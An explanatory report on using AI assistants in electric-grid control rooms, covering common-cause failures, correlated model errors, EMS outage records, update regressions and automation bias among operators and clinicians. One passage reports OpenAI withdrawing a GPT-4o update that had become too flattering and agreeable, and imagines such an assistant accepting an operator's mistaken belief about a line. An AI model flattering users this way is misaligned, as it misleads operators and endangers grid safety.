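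Finding errors of that second kind requires comparing predictions with events. Whitely and colleagues recommended measuring whether contingency analysis had correctly identified the contingencies that later occurred, and how accurate its results were. Utilities could do the same for an assistant by saving each important answer with the data behind it, then comparing the answer with what the grid did next. Large disturbances are rare, but lines trip often enough to build up a record. For an assistant that drafts or sends instructions, the 2017 dispatch case also supports fixed limits on the size of any change and an override that operators have practised using.

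AI assistants can take in the same stale statuses, wrong limits and incomplete grid models as older programs. Given such data, a state estimator may report a mismatch or fail to solve, but an assistant can produce a clear and plausible answer, so the warning has to come from software and readings outside the assistant.

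## Backups and second checks that fail together

Two programs that read the same wrong breaker status can give the same wrong result. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and the backup or check meant to cover for it. A system and its backup can also share a power supply, a cable or a piece of code, and two language models can share much of what they learned in training.

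### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose a control room has two servers, and each is out of action 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be down together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. To allow for shared faults, engineers use a beta factor, *β*, the fraction of each system's failures that also disable the other. If each system fails with probability *p*, then

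P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

The term *βp* covers shared faults, and the squared term covers separate faults that happen to coincide. With a *β* of 10%, the result is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. That is roughly eleven times the figure for independent failures and equals more than nine hours a year.

Shared faults make up over 90% of that total, so adding a third identical server would barely help. The chance of losing all three would still be about 0.0010, compared with one in a million if the servers failed independently. Halving *β* to 5% would cut the chance of losing both original servers by about 45%. A utility may therefore gain more from making its backup different from the primary than from buying another copy.

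The 10% here is an assumption, and published outage records are not enough to calculate the true figure. NERC analysed 220 EMS failures from 2018 to 2020, each lasting at least 30 minutes. Failures where a backup took over within seconds were not counted, so nobody can compare the shared faults with the ordinary ones that backups covered.

### Shared cables, switches and power

A utility can buy data links from two telecom companies, along two routes, and still have both pass through one building. NERC warned reliability coordinators that such routes may meet at a common hub, and advised them to test the arrangement by simulating the hub's failure. NERC also reported a related case from 2019, in which a telecom provider's equipment malfunctioned and a coordinator's data links to its neighbours kept dropping out for nine hours.

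Circuits that normally use separate routes can also end up sharing one temporarily. One transmission company had a fibre-optic path and a microwave path to its substations. During planned work on the microwave path, it moved circuits onto the fibre, although a diagram of the normal network would still have shown two paths. The fibre then failed, and the company could not monitor or control several remote substations for 11 and a half hours.

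Networks can also fail through broadcast storms. A network switch copies certain messages to every device connected to it. If a stray cable forms a loop, the copies come back, the switch copies them again, and the traffic grows until nothing else can get through. A backup server on the same network does not help, because the storm cuts it off too. Broadcast storms caused four complete losses of EMS function in NERC's 2018–2020 data.

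NERC's *Networking Packet Broadcast Storms* (2018) traces one broadcast storm to a conference room. Staff preparing for a training class turned off loop protection on one network port, and nobody turned it back on. Later, an internet phone replaced the room's old one, and somebody ran a second cable from the new phone to another wall socket. This created a loop, and the utility lost SCADA for several hours.

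In another case, a technician copied an existing switch's settings to a new switch but forgot to change the new switch's network address. The duplicate address caused a storm that made the main control centre lose all its SCADA data. A third utility had put substation and business traffic on separate virtual networks, which divide traffic by software settings, but both ran through the same physical switches. A storm on the substation side stopped the business traffic too. NERC therefore prefers separate equipment for SCADA, although it costs more than virtual networks.

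A system and its backup can also fail together because they depend on the same power supply. Loss of power caused 16 of the 220 failures, although the control rooms, data centres and substations had redundant supplies. NERC recommended monthly tests of backup generators, batteries and the switches between them. A system and its backup can also share a clock. Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* lists a 2025 case of lost monitoring and control under the title "GPS Clock Failure".

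### Trouble with failover

A backup can take over at the right time only if something detects that the main system has failed. NERC's *Loss of Energy Management System Functionality due to Server Resource Deadlock* (2022) describes a company whose EMS servers locked up because of a flaw in their antivirus software. The EMS was unavailable for 31 minutes, and for another 81 minutes the following weekend. Processor load, memory use and the other usual measures of server health stayed within limits, so automatic failover never started. Staff had to move programs to working servers by hand.

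The company had tested the antivirus software, but its test servers handled far fewer files than the live ones, and the flaw appeared only under heavy use. After the first failure, the supplier blamed a faulty malware signature, the pattern the software uses to recognise an attack. Staff installed a new signature and switched the affected services back on. The servers locked up again five days later, and the supplier then found the flaw in the antivirus engine. Nine years earlier, NERC's *SCADA Failure Resulting in Reduced Monitoring Functionality* (2013) had warned that security software can affect reliability in unpredictable ways.

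The opposite error is for a backup to take over while the main system is still running. In a case that PJM summarised in 2025, two communication servers lost contact with each other and both acted as the primary, which engineers call a split brain. Their databases no longer matched, and staff had to restart the whole EMS. The recommended remedy was to use more than two servers, so that one that can still reach most of the group can safely act as the primary and an isolated one can give up that role. In another of the 2025 cases, a damaged link carried traffic in only one direction, so the servers appeared healthy but were sending no data.

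A failover can also stop halfway. In 2023, according to PJM, one firewall did not fully take over from another, and the operators' screens froze. They had no reliable monitoring for more than 30 minutes, until the company moved to its backup control centre. NERC's *Loss of EMS* (2013) describes a case in which staff had shut down a login server for maintenance. The system should have sent login requests to a remote server but did not, so operators could not use an EMS that was otherwise available.

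Automatic recovery can make a small fault much larger. NERC's *EMS Recovery Strategy* describes a case in which a critical program briefly lost communication and the recovery process rebooted every server and workstation in the EMS. Operators could not monitor or control the grid during the 47-minute restart.

Putting the backup in another building does not protect against faulty code that both sites run. NERC found that, in 2020, a task needed for automatic generation control stopped at one of two fully redundant control centres and, four minutes later, at the other. Both had received the same modified line of code. NERC's *Failure of EMS While Performing Database Update* (2013) recommended separating main and auxiliary centres so that an error in one database could not spread to the other.

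Failover problems have continued. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a new lesson called "SCADA Failover Event". Texas RE (2026), the reliability organisation for the Texas grid, also listed the lesson in its July newsletter.

### When two models make the same mistake

A developer may use a second language model to check an assistant's answers. The second model will catch some errors, particularly those caused by the randomness in how models write, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that has the same cause in both models. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, so models from different companies can pick up the same misconception. They can also misread a question in the same way. If an operator asks whether a line is overloaded and both models use its emergency rating, they will agree that the line is fine when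 its load is above the normal rating but below the emergency one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards and a résumé-matching task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models, which a utility would naturally choose, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

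The leaderboard questions were not about power grids, so the 60% figure may not hold in a control room. It does indicate how much a buyer might overestimate the models' independence. Suppose two models each get 500 of 10,000 four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 25 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 8. Now suppose half of each model's errors fall on the same 250 questions, because those questions are hard, and the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of them. They would then share 150 wrong answers, about 18 times as many.

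Comparing the two models is still worthwhile because it would expose 350 of the first model's 500 errors. But it is dangerous to treat agreement as proof. A majority vote among the six models that Jin and colleagues tested would have discarded the highest overload figure without establishing whether it was right.

A utility can measure the overlap for its own work by giving both models the same recorded cases that have known answers and counting the wrong answers they share. Each model's error rate is not enough to determine the overlap, because two models that are each 95% accurate could share almost none of their mistakes or nearly all of them.

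### Cloud and local hosting

A provider outage is easier to notice than a shared mistake, but it can affect many utilities at once. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the service that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models were unavailable or badly impaired for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's incident report, new monitoring software had overloaded the systems that manage its server clusters. OpenAI had found no problem on a test cluster because the fault appeared only on clusters above a certain size. Testing had missed the antivirus flaw in much the same way.

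A utility that keeps a second company's model as a backup may still lose access to both models at once, because both companies can rely on the same third company. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Cloudflare traced the fault to a configuration file that had grown too large for its software to load.

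Fraunhofer's GridCompanion and the SEA-IT dashboard avoid this dependence by running on local computers. But a local assistant may share the control centre's power, network switches, security software and IT staff with the EMS. A broadcast storm could then disable both the assistant and the operators' main displays. Operators might still be able to use a cloud assistant during such a fault if they had a separate connection to it. Local hosting also requires buying suitable processors, keeping spares and having repair staff on call.

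The two arrangements differ most in how far a failure spreads. If ten utilities run their own servers, a power fault at one leaves the other nine with working assistants. If all ten use one cloud provider, an outage there can affect them all, perhaps along with the reliability coordinator they would ask for help. But ten local copies of the same model are likely to give similar wrong answers, however well the utilities separate their equipment.

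If operators receive alarms through an AI assistant, ordinary software must restore the full alarm list as soon as the assistant stops. Starting a second copy of the assistant may not be enough, because the same model given the same input can make the same mistake. FirstEnergy's alarm program similarly stayed stalled after failover moved it to another server.

### Backups that work differently

The company with the antivirus fault kept control of its grid because it could still monitor it by other means. NERC noted that regional dispatch centres had separate SCADA systems that still covered every substation on the main grid, and that their staff reported anything abnormal. The reliability coordinator confirmed that its own contingency analysis was working. It also sent the company its area control error every ten minutes, a measure of how far an area's generation is from what it should be.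 The operators then set the output of power plants by hand. This was much slower than automatic generation control and needed people at several sites, but it did not depend on the locked servers.

An assistant needs backups that are just as different from it. Suppose each of the three lines into the city is carrying 350 megawatts and has a limit of 500, and the assistant wrongly reports that losing line A would not overload line C. The operator could check the report in several ways without a language model.

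| Check | What the operator learns | What it may still share with the assistant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional contingency analysis | Line C would carry 525 MW | Breaker statuses, limits and the grid model | A second program to maintain, and a wait for the result |
| Readings direct from the substations | Each line is carrying 350 MW now | Meters and communication links | Separate links and displays; the operator must work out the effect of an outage |
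| Telephone call to the other end of the line | Whether the line is in service and what the meter there shows | The telephone network, or the other person's software | Several minutes of two people's time |

The conventional calculation can be simple enough for an operator to do on paper. NERC reported that when a company lost its state estimator in 2020, the company assessed the grid with line outage distribution factors, each of which gives the share of a lost line's flow that will move to another line. If three identical lines each carry 350 megawatts and line A fails, half of its flow moves to line C, which then carries 350 + 0.5 × 350 = 525 megawatts. But the factors change whenever the layout of the grid does, and the method does not calculate voltages, so it could not have predicted the voltage collapse in Wyoming.

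Telephones need a separate network too. In a case published in 2022, faults on one network path cut off both the EMS and the internet telephones at a backup control centre for 25 minutes, according to NERC. A check by phone is also not independent if the person who answers asks the same model instead of reading a meter.

In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a local distribution grid run by three AI agents. One forecast demand and renewable output, another estimated voltages, and the third, a language-model type of agent, sent orders to batteries and renewable generators. An automatic checker compared the agents' messages with measurements and a simplified physical model of the grid, and repaired unsafe orders. In the worst case without the checker, an error of units or scale in the third agent's message pushed the voltage to 1.067 times its nominal value, above the limit of 1.05,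 though no meter was faulty and no agent reported an error. With the checker, the voltage reached only 1.043.

Over the test days, the checker kept every part of the grid within its voltage limits. Without protection, voltages were outside the limits in 0.07% of cases, and simpler detectors with the same repair step did nearly as well as the full checker. To keep the grid safe, the system held back 8.9% more renewable output than a controller that knew the grid's true state. Although the checker's independent calculation can catch impossible voltages, it mostly missed messages that were out of date but consistent with one another.

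A backup that differs in design from the main system takes more work than an identical one, because staff have to maintain and learn both designs and decide which to believe when they disagree. For communications, NERC's *Loss of Substation Data Circuits to SCADA* (2018) suggests having the most critical substations report to both control centres at the same time, over entirely separate paths. The company has to pay for the second path every day, but it doesn't have to switch over in an emergency. Where switching is still necessary, the document advises checking that every critical part of the standby works before relying on it. Utilities could test the backup for an AI assistant by disconnecting the assistant, its provider and its network link during a drill, and seeing what the operators can still do.

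AI assistants in control rooms are also subject to common-cause failure, and separating their equipment does not fully prevent it. Engineers already know how to separate power supplies, networks and hosting, though they do not always do it. But two models on entirely separate equipment can both be working normally and still give the same wrong answer, so important decisions also need a check from a solver, a meter or another person.

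## Software updates and the record of outages since 2013

Most EMS failures do no harm to the grid, which keeps running while staff repair the software. NERC analysed 220 failures from 2018 to 2020, and none led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or any customer's supply. An earlier NERC analysis covered 521 failures from October 2013 to April 2019, or about 93 a year. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added.

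State estimation or contingency analysis failed in 103 of the 220 cases (47%), and SCADA in 77 (35%). Most of the rest were lost links to substations or other control centres. Losing SCADA is usually worse, because operators can no longer see the state of the breakers or open and close them remotely. The median failure lasted 60 minutes in 2018 and 2019, and 62.5 minutes in 2020.

The lack of customer losses is encouraging, but chance alone could explain it. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) gives an average outage of 77 minutes for 2020 to 2024 and an availability of 99.992%, or about 42 minutes of downtime a year for a typical system. Suppose each of 100 control rooms has one dangerous two-hour disturbance a year, at a random time. Each disturbance would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of overlapping with an EMS outage, so an overlap would occur somewhere about once in 50 years. A few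 years without one are therefore weak evidence of how well operators would cope. Real overlaps are probably more common, because a disturbance can itself trigger a fault. FirstEnergy's alarm processor, for example, stalled only when an unusual combination of alarms arrived.

### How a reporting change affected the count

Reported failures fell from 88 in 2018 to 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. Readers can use NERC's totals and percentages to work out which functions account for the fall.

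| Year | All failures | State estimation or contingency analysis | SCADA | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 88 | 48 | 23 | 17 |
| 2019 | 74 | 36 | 24 | 14 |
| 2020 | 58 | 19 | 30 | 9 |

Losses of state estimation or contingency analysis fell by 29, accounting for almost all of the total decline of 30, while losses of SCADA rose. On 1 April 2019, a revised reporting standard had taken effect in the United States and several Canadian provinces. It clearly required reports only when a control centre completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid for at least 30 minutes. Companies that lose only their state estimator can still report this voluntarily, but NERC concluded that many had stopped doing so.

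Canada provides a rough comparison because the new standard was not in force in several provinces. Canadian reliability coordinators reported 4 failures in 2018, 7 in 2019 and 9 in 2020, while US coordinators reported 8, 3 and 2. The numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if the standard had reduced reporting more than it reduced failures.

NERC also suggested that some of the improvement was real. Many companies had hired staff to support the state estimator around the clock, and they fixed more problems before the 30-minute threshold for a report. At transmission companies, the median reported loss of state estimation or contingency analysis grew from 46 minutes in 2018 to 73 in 2020. This is consistent with staff fixing the easy problems faster, which would leave only the hard ones in the data, but also with companies no longer reporting their shorter failures.

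The figures from 2020 onward are easier to compare because that was the first full year under the new standard. NERC counted 231 failures from 2020 to 2024, including 33 in 2023 and 42 in 2024. If the 2020 count is still 58, that leaves 98 for 2021 and 2022 together. A fall from 58 in 2020 to 42 in 2024 is harder to attribute to the new standard, although some companies may have been slow to adjust to it. The most serious failures seem to have declined less. NERC recorded 30 losses of SCADA in 2020 and 27 complete losses of monitoring or control in 2024, but the two categories may not match exactly.

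Regional outages in 2025 were similar in length. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) lists five losses of SCADA or EMS functions, averaging about 79 minutes. The main state estimator in Texas nevertheless reached a solution in more than 99.98% of its runs. The Midwest had four failures, averaging 84 minutes, according to a regional assessment reprinted in the North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026). All four happened during or shortly after routine maintenance.

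### Causes of the outages

NERC's analysts coded the causes of 203 of the 220 failures from 2018 to 2020. They attributed 67 to management and organisation, the largest group, which made up a third of the coded failures and half of the 135 for which they found a root cause. Design and engineering came second, with 27% of the 135. Management and organisation includes staffing, supervision and planning as well as the control of changes, so the figures don't show how many failures came from badly managed changes alone.

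These percentages probably understate software faults. One common reason for finding no root cause was that the defect was in a supplier's product. The supplier sent a patch and the trouble stopped, but the utility never learned what had been wrong.

The analysts also listed contributing causes, and a failure can have several. Software failure appeared 56 times, second to communication problems, with 69. Wrong settings after maintenance or a modification appeared 38 times, and errors that staff could not detect, largely because alarms were missing, appeared 36 times. For 2020 to 2024, NERC ranked software first, ahead of communications and maintenance, but its software category included modelling errors and corrupted databases as well as bugs.

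Many of NERC's examples began with a change to a system that had been working. One company updated its model of neighbouring grids with a file from its reliability coordinator. The file came from the coordinator's market system, where many of the voltage settings were wrong or out of date, and the company's state estimator stopped solving. At another company, staff working from home updated network equipment and accidentally interrupted SCADA. The update also cut their remote connection, so they did not notice the interruption. NERC thought including someone from the control room on their call would have exposed the problem immediately. In 2024, a company replaced a failed satellite clock, set up the new time source incorrectly and lost all monitoring and control.

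### An alarm message two characters too long

Companies lost automatic generation control only twice in the 2018–2020 data, both times because of a bug in a regular update. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) describes the case in which the same faulty code stopped two control centres on 10 December 2019. Every week, the company's staff would update this software at the standby centre, move control there, and then update the main centre.

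That week's update changed the wording of an alarm that reported a jump in a measure of unplanned power exchange with neighbouring areas, giving the old and new values in megawatts. Values beyond 999 had appeared only as asterisks, so the programmers widened both number fields from four characters to five. This lengthened the message from 79 characters to 81, but the program had reserved space for only 80.

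The updated program ran normally at the standby centre for about an hour and a quarter, because the alarm appeared only when the value changed by more than 200 megawatts. The value then jumped from 71 to 338 megawatts. The program tried to write the alarm's 81 characters into a space for 80, and the task that controlled generation stopped.

The software staff noticed immediately but could not restart the task, so they advised the dispatcher to move control back to the main centre. They had updated that centre too, and it produced the same alarm. Its task stopped four minutes after the first. The dispatcher telephoned the power plants and told them to hold their output steady. Programmers restored the system by making it ignore the alarm, and later that day they shortened the message to 72 characters.

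A single test with a jump of more than 200 megawatts would have found the bug. NERC recommended testing every change, however small, and running an update at one centre long enough to expose problems before installing it at the other. The delay would have kept a working copy of the old program available. But running an update for longer tests an alarm only if something triggers it, and in this case nothing had done so for more than an hour.

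The company also wrote a script to calculate the maximum length of every alarm message. This was probably the more useful response, because it could find the same fault in alarms nobody had thought to test. The company now requires a record of who wrote each change, who tested it, and the evidence that the test succeeded.

### Testing on a system that does not match

Testing can also miss a fault when the test system differs from the live one. In August 2021, NERC published a lesson about companies whose EMS had failed because of mismatched software versions. The companies had a development system for preparing changes, a quality assurance system for testing them, and a production system for the operators.

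Suppose the development system runs a newer version of the software than production. Staff build a database that works in development, then copy it to production, where the older software may not be able to read one of the new entries. This can happen even if neither version has a bug. If the quality assurance system also runs the newer version, the database will pass its tests there and still fail when operators need it.

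PJM (2021) reports that one company fixed its version mismatch by installing the development system's version on every production and backup SCADA server at both control centres. PJM advised comparing the versions on all three systems during database maintenance and working with suppliers on patch procedures. It also advised against making a database change directly on the production system if the change needs checking against SCADA. In 2022, NERC described several more EMS outages that occurred while companies that all had the same supplier were installing databases.

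An update can also leave a program running but make its output wrong. In the 2023 case, a scheduled quarterly update of the grid model caused generation control to send invalid instructions to power plants. According to PJM, the sign of trouble was that the area control error moved outside its expected range. This failure is closer than the 2019 case to what can go wrong with a language model, because the program kept running.

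### What can change in an assistant

A control-room assistant has several parts that people may update separately, including the language model, the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls and the prompt (the developers' standing instructions to the model). The company hosting the model may also change the software that runs it.

A developer might edit an alarm assistant's prompt to limit summaries to 100 words. Summaries on ordinary days were already shorter than that, so nothing appears to change. But during a flood of alarms, the assistant may leave out important ones to stay within the limit. Tests on ordinary days would miss this, much as the generation control program ran normally until the value jumped.

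Adding documents can stop the model from receiving one it needs, even if nobody edits the existing documents. Suppose the retrieval software passes the five best matches to the model, and the correct switching procedure for a line usually ranks fourth. If engineers add three reports about the same line that all rank higher, the procedure will drop to seventh and the model won't receive it. A check that the procedure exists will still pass, because it is still in the store.

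Replacing the model itself can affect every kind of answer. Engineers call a change that breaks something that used to work a regression. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, close to guessing, while performance on some other tasks improved. The share of its code that would run as written fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version often put formatting marks around the code, which a person would ignore but which would cause an error in a program expecting only code.

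These models are old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison still shows that a new version can be better at some tasks and much worse at others. A utility therefore cannot assume that a model with higher general scores will read its outage notes at least as well as the one it replaces.

Developers can miss regressions in their own products too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said its standard evaluations and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for that fault. In a control room, an overly agreeable assistant might accept an operator's mistaken belief that a line was in service.

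Even a fixed model can give worse answers if the software that runs it changes. In September 2025, Anthropic traced several weeks of degraded answers from its Claude models to three faults in the systems that ran them. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem users were reporting. Recording the model's version number would not have revealed this kind of fault.

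### Regression tests for a language model

After a change to EMS software, NERC recommends regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to find out whether anything has broken. With a conventional program, engineers can often trace which parts use a changed line of code and concentrate on those, though they can still miss a connection, as the programmers who changed the alarm message did. With a language model, nobody can trace which answers a new version or a reworded prompt will affect, so testers have to cover everything the utility relies on the assistant to do.

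A utility could test each new version of an AI system on recorded questions, alarm floods and outage requests with known answers. Conventional solvers can supply many of the answers, so ordinary software can do the marking. The utility has to compare the versions case by case, because equal scores can include different errors. If both versions answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, the new one may have corrected 30 answers and broken 30 others, and one of the newly wrong answers might concern the loss of a major line.

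A single run is unreliable because answers vary randomly. If the new version answers a question correctly 90% of the time, one run will usually miss the weakness. If the runs are independent, five have a 41% chance of producing at least one wrong answer, and 20 have an 88% chance. Running every case 20 times may be expensive, so a utility could repeat only the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous.

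Tests also have to resemble live conditions, which they did not in NERC's antivirus case. An AI assistant that performs well on ten alarms may similarly fail on a thousand, or when its input includes several hours of earlier conversation.

Running the old and new versions side by side would catch some problems that stored cases miss. If two versions of Genie made different flagging decisions on 2% of a night's roughly 500 outage requests, reviewers would have about ten cases to examine, which seems manageable. The software should compare only the decisions, because correct explanations can be worded differently. This method would still miss any request that both versions got wrong.

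### Freezing a version

A utility can avoid many unplanned changes by freezing the assistant, meaning that nobody changes any part of it without a new test. The freeze has to cover the prompt, tools, retrieval settings and hosting software as well as the model. The 2021 version mismatch is a good reason to record all of these for both the test and live systems. Saving the same record with each answer would also help investigators reproduce mistakes.

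Freezing a model is easier when it runs on local computers. A grid operator using GridCompanion, for example, can keep the same model for as long as it wants. Cloud providers commonly offer fixed versions too, but they eventually retire them, and customers must then switch to a new model on the provider's schedule. A contract could require enough notice to repeat the tests.

The documents cannot go unchanged for long, because procedures and equipment limits change. Holding back a corrected limit until the next quarterly test could be more dangerous than adding it immediately. A utility could allow urgent corrections after testing the assistant on a few questions about the affected equipment, then run the full set later. It also needs a way to return to the previous version of the assistant without restoring an obsolete limit.

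Freezing software also preserves its existing faults. FirstEnergy had made no major update to its EMS for five years when the alarm processor stalled in 2003. Operators also cannot delay security patches indefinitely. The sensible policy is to update one control centre first and keep the old version at the other until the new one has passed tests that include rare emergencies.

Bad updates can also affect control-room assistants, but the faults can be harder to notice. An older program often stops after a bad update, so staff know it needs repair. An assistant can keep giving mostly the same answers but get a few wrong, with no sign of a fault until someone checks one of those few.

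## When operators trust the screen

An operator can catch an AI assistant's wrong answer only by comparing it with other evidence. On 14 August 2003, callers kept telling FirstEnergy's operators about line trips, but for more than an hour the operators believed their own displays. This was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, over other evidence.

Believing a display over a single caller can be sensible. Suppose people who phone to report a line trip are wrong 1% of the time, and the alarm processor is down 0.1% of the time but otherwise never misses a trip. If someone reports a trip and no alarm has sounded, a mistaken caller is about ten times as likely as a failed alarm processor, so the chance of a failure is only about 9%. If someone else then reports a trip on a different line, also without an alarm, the chance of a failure rises to about 91%,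 because two independent callers would both be wrong only once in 10,000 times.

An operator who judges each call separately will estimate 9% every time and dismiss every caller. This is why FirstEnergy's failure to share information between desks mattered so much. Two calls from one utility about the same line would count for less than two independent calls, because a single faulty meter could explain both.

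### Omission and commission

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, summarises earlier research on errors caused by automation bias. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice.

FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites errors of commission: clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat a quarter of the time. A stopped alarm processor mostly causes errors of omission, but an assistant that recommends actions can cause both kinds, by leaving out an overloaded line or by proposing a switching step that overloads one.

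A review of aviation, medical and military studies, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks under mental load. Earlier results on time pressure conflict, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes from them that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

### Acting on the first familiar pattern

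Experienced people under pressure tend to recognise a situation as a familiar type, imagine how the usual response would turn out, and act if it seems likely to work. They seldom list their options and compare them. The psychologist Gary Klein called this process recognition-primed decision making, and Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024), in *Digital Twin + AI*, apply his model to grid operators.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which contingency analysis predicts that losing a certain line would pull the voltage in one area down to 80% of normal. The operator works through a series of yes-or-no questions, checking whether the voltage is below 92%, whether there are capacitors nearby to support it, and whether there is a power plant nearby that can start. If the voltage would still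 be too low, the operator cuts off some customers. The operating manual in the example allows 15 minutes for all this, so a practised routine is valuable.

The routine works only if the operator has recognised the right problem. FirstEnergy's operators thought the trouble was on somebody else's system, and a call about a disturbance fits that explanation as well as the true one. An assistant could reinforce such a mistake by suggesting a familiar explanation before the operator has looked at the evidence. If it labels a group of alarms a communications fault, the operator may start the procedure for that fault while a line is out of service.

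NERC's 2017 guideline divides awareness of the grid into perceiving its condition, understanding what that condition means and projecting what will happen next. The loss of FirstEnergy's alarms mainly impaired operators' perception. An AI assistant can give operators wrong answers at all three levels, and those answers may be consistent enough to seem to confirm one another.

### Tests with grid operators

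Wenskovitch and colleagues tested a recommendation tool called ACAT in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, with one pilot participant. ACAT used a neural network, not a language model, to suggest ways to clear problems that contingency analysis had found. Over parts of three days, the participant worked through seven scenarios on a 118-node model grid, both with ACAT and with only the operating procedures.

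The operator trusted ACAT less than the procedures in five of the seven scenarios, with average scores of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios, and said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified substations by number, although operators know them by name. It also often recommended cutting off customers, which he never needed to do. One person's results don't show how operators in general behave, and the overall difference in speed could be due to chance. The test was still useful, because measuring only ACAT's accuracy would not have revealed the problem with the substation names.

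*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial of GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch grid operator TenneT that recommends switching actions to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. The trial was part of the European project AI4REALNET and included all eight senior operators who use the tool. They scored 90 out of 100 on set tasks, and their trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three of them also rated the tool's ease of use at 92 out of 100 and reported almost no workload.

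The test never included a poor recommendation, so it showed that operators could use GridOptions but not whether they would notice its mistakes. Viebahn and colleagues propose testing this next and note that a heavier workload might change the results.

GridOptions offers several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues expect this to make operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little. That is plausible, because comparing options requires thought, but the operators' test did not measure reliance. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, the project's official report to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios and methods for measuring trust and workload, but gives no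 results from operators.

In recordings, three TenneT operators sometimes skipped the final step of opening the substation drawing to see the exact switching actions, because they already knew which actions the plan involved. This shortcut is normal for experts and saves time, but it could let through a plan that differed from the usual one by a single breaker.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have run more direct tests by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers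 had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so nobody can tell how much the training helped. But the training did not fully protect the doctors, even though they were free to ignore the model.

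Experience helps only up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
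|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each suggestion was only a category, with no supporting argument. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

People may also trust a machine over a person who disagrees with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, and then answered those five again. In one of the paper's four experiments, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

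When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently wrong model only 21% of the time. Without this feedback, such a model persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently accurate one persuaded them no more often.

Grid operators can quickly catch some of an AI assistant's errors but not others. If the assistant wrongly reports that a breaker is open, the operator can see the error on the display within seconds. But the operator will probably never find out if the assistant was wrong that the grid could withstand the loss of a line, because on most days the line does not fail. An assistant could therefore earn trust with accurate answers about breakers and keep it while giving poor answers about contingencies.

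### How well others stand in for dispatchers

Experiments with students and online workers probably exaggerate automation bias among dispatchers, the operators who direct the grid. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the studies that found it also tested experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker. Many of the others used online workers, who had little reason to review the AI's advice carefully.

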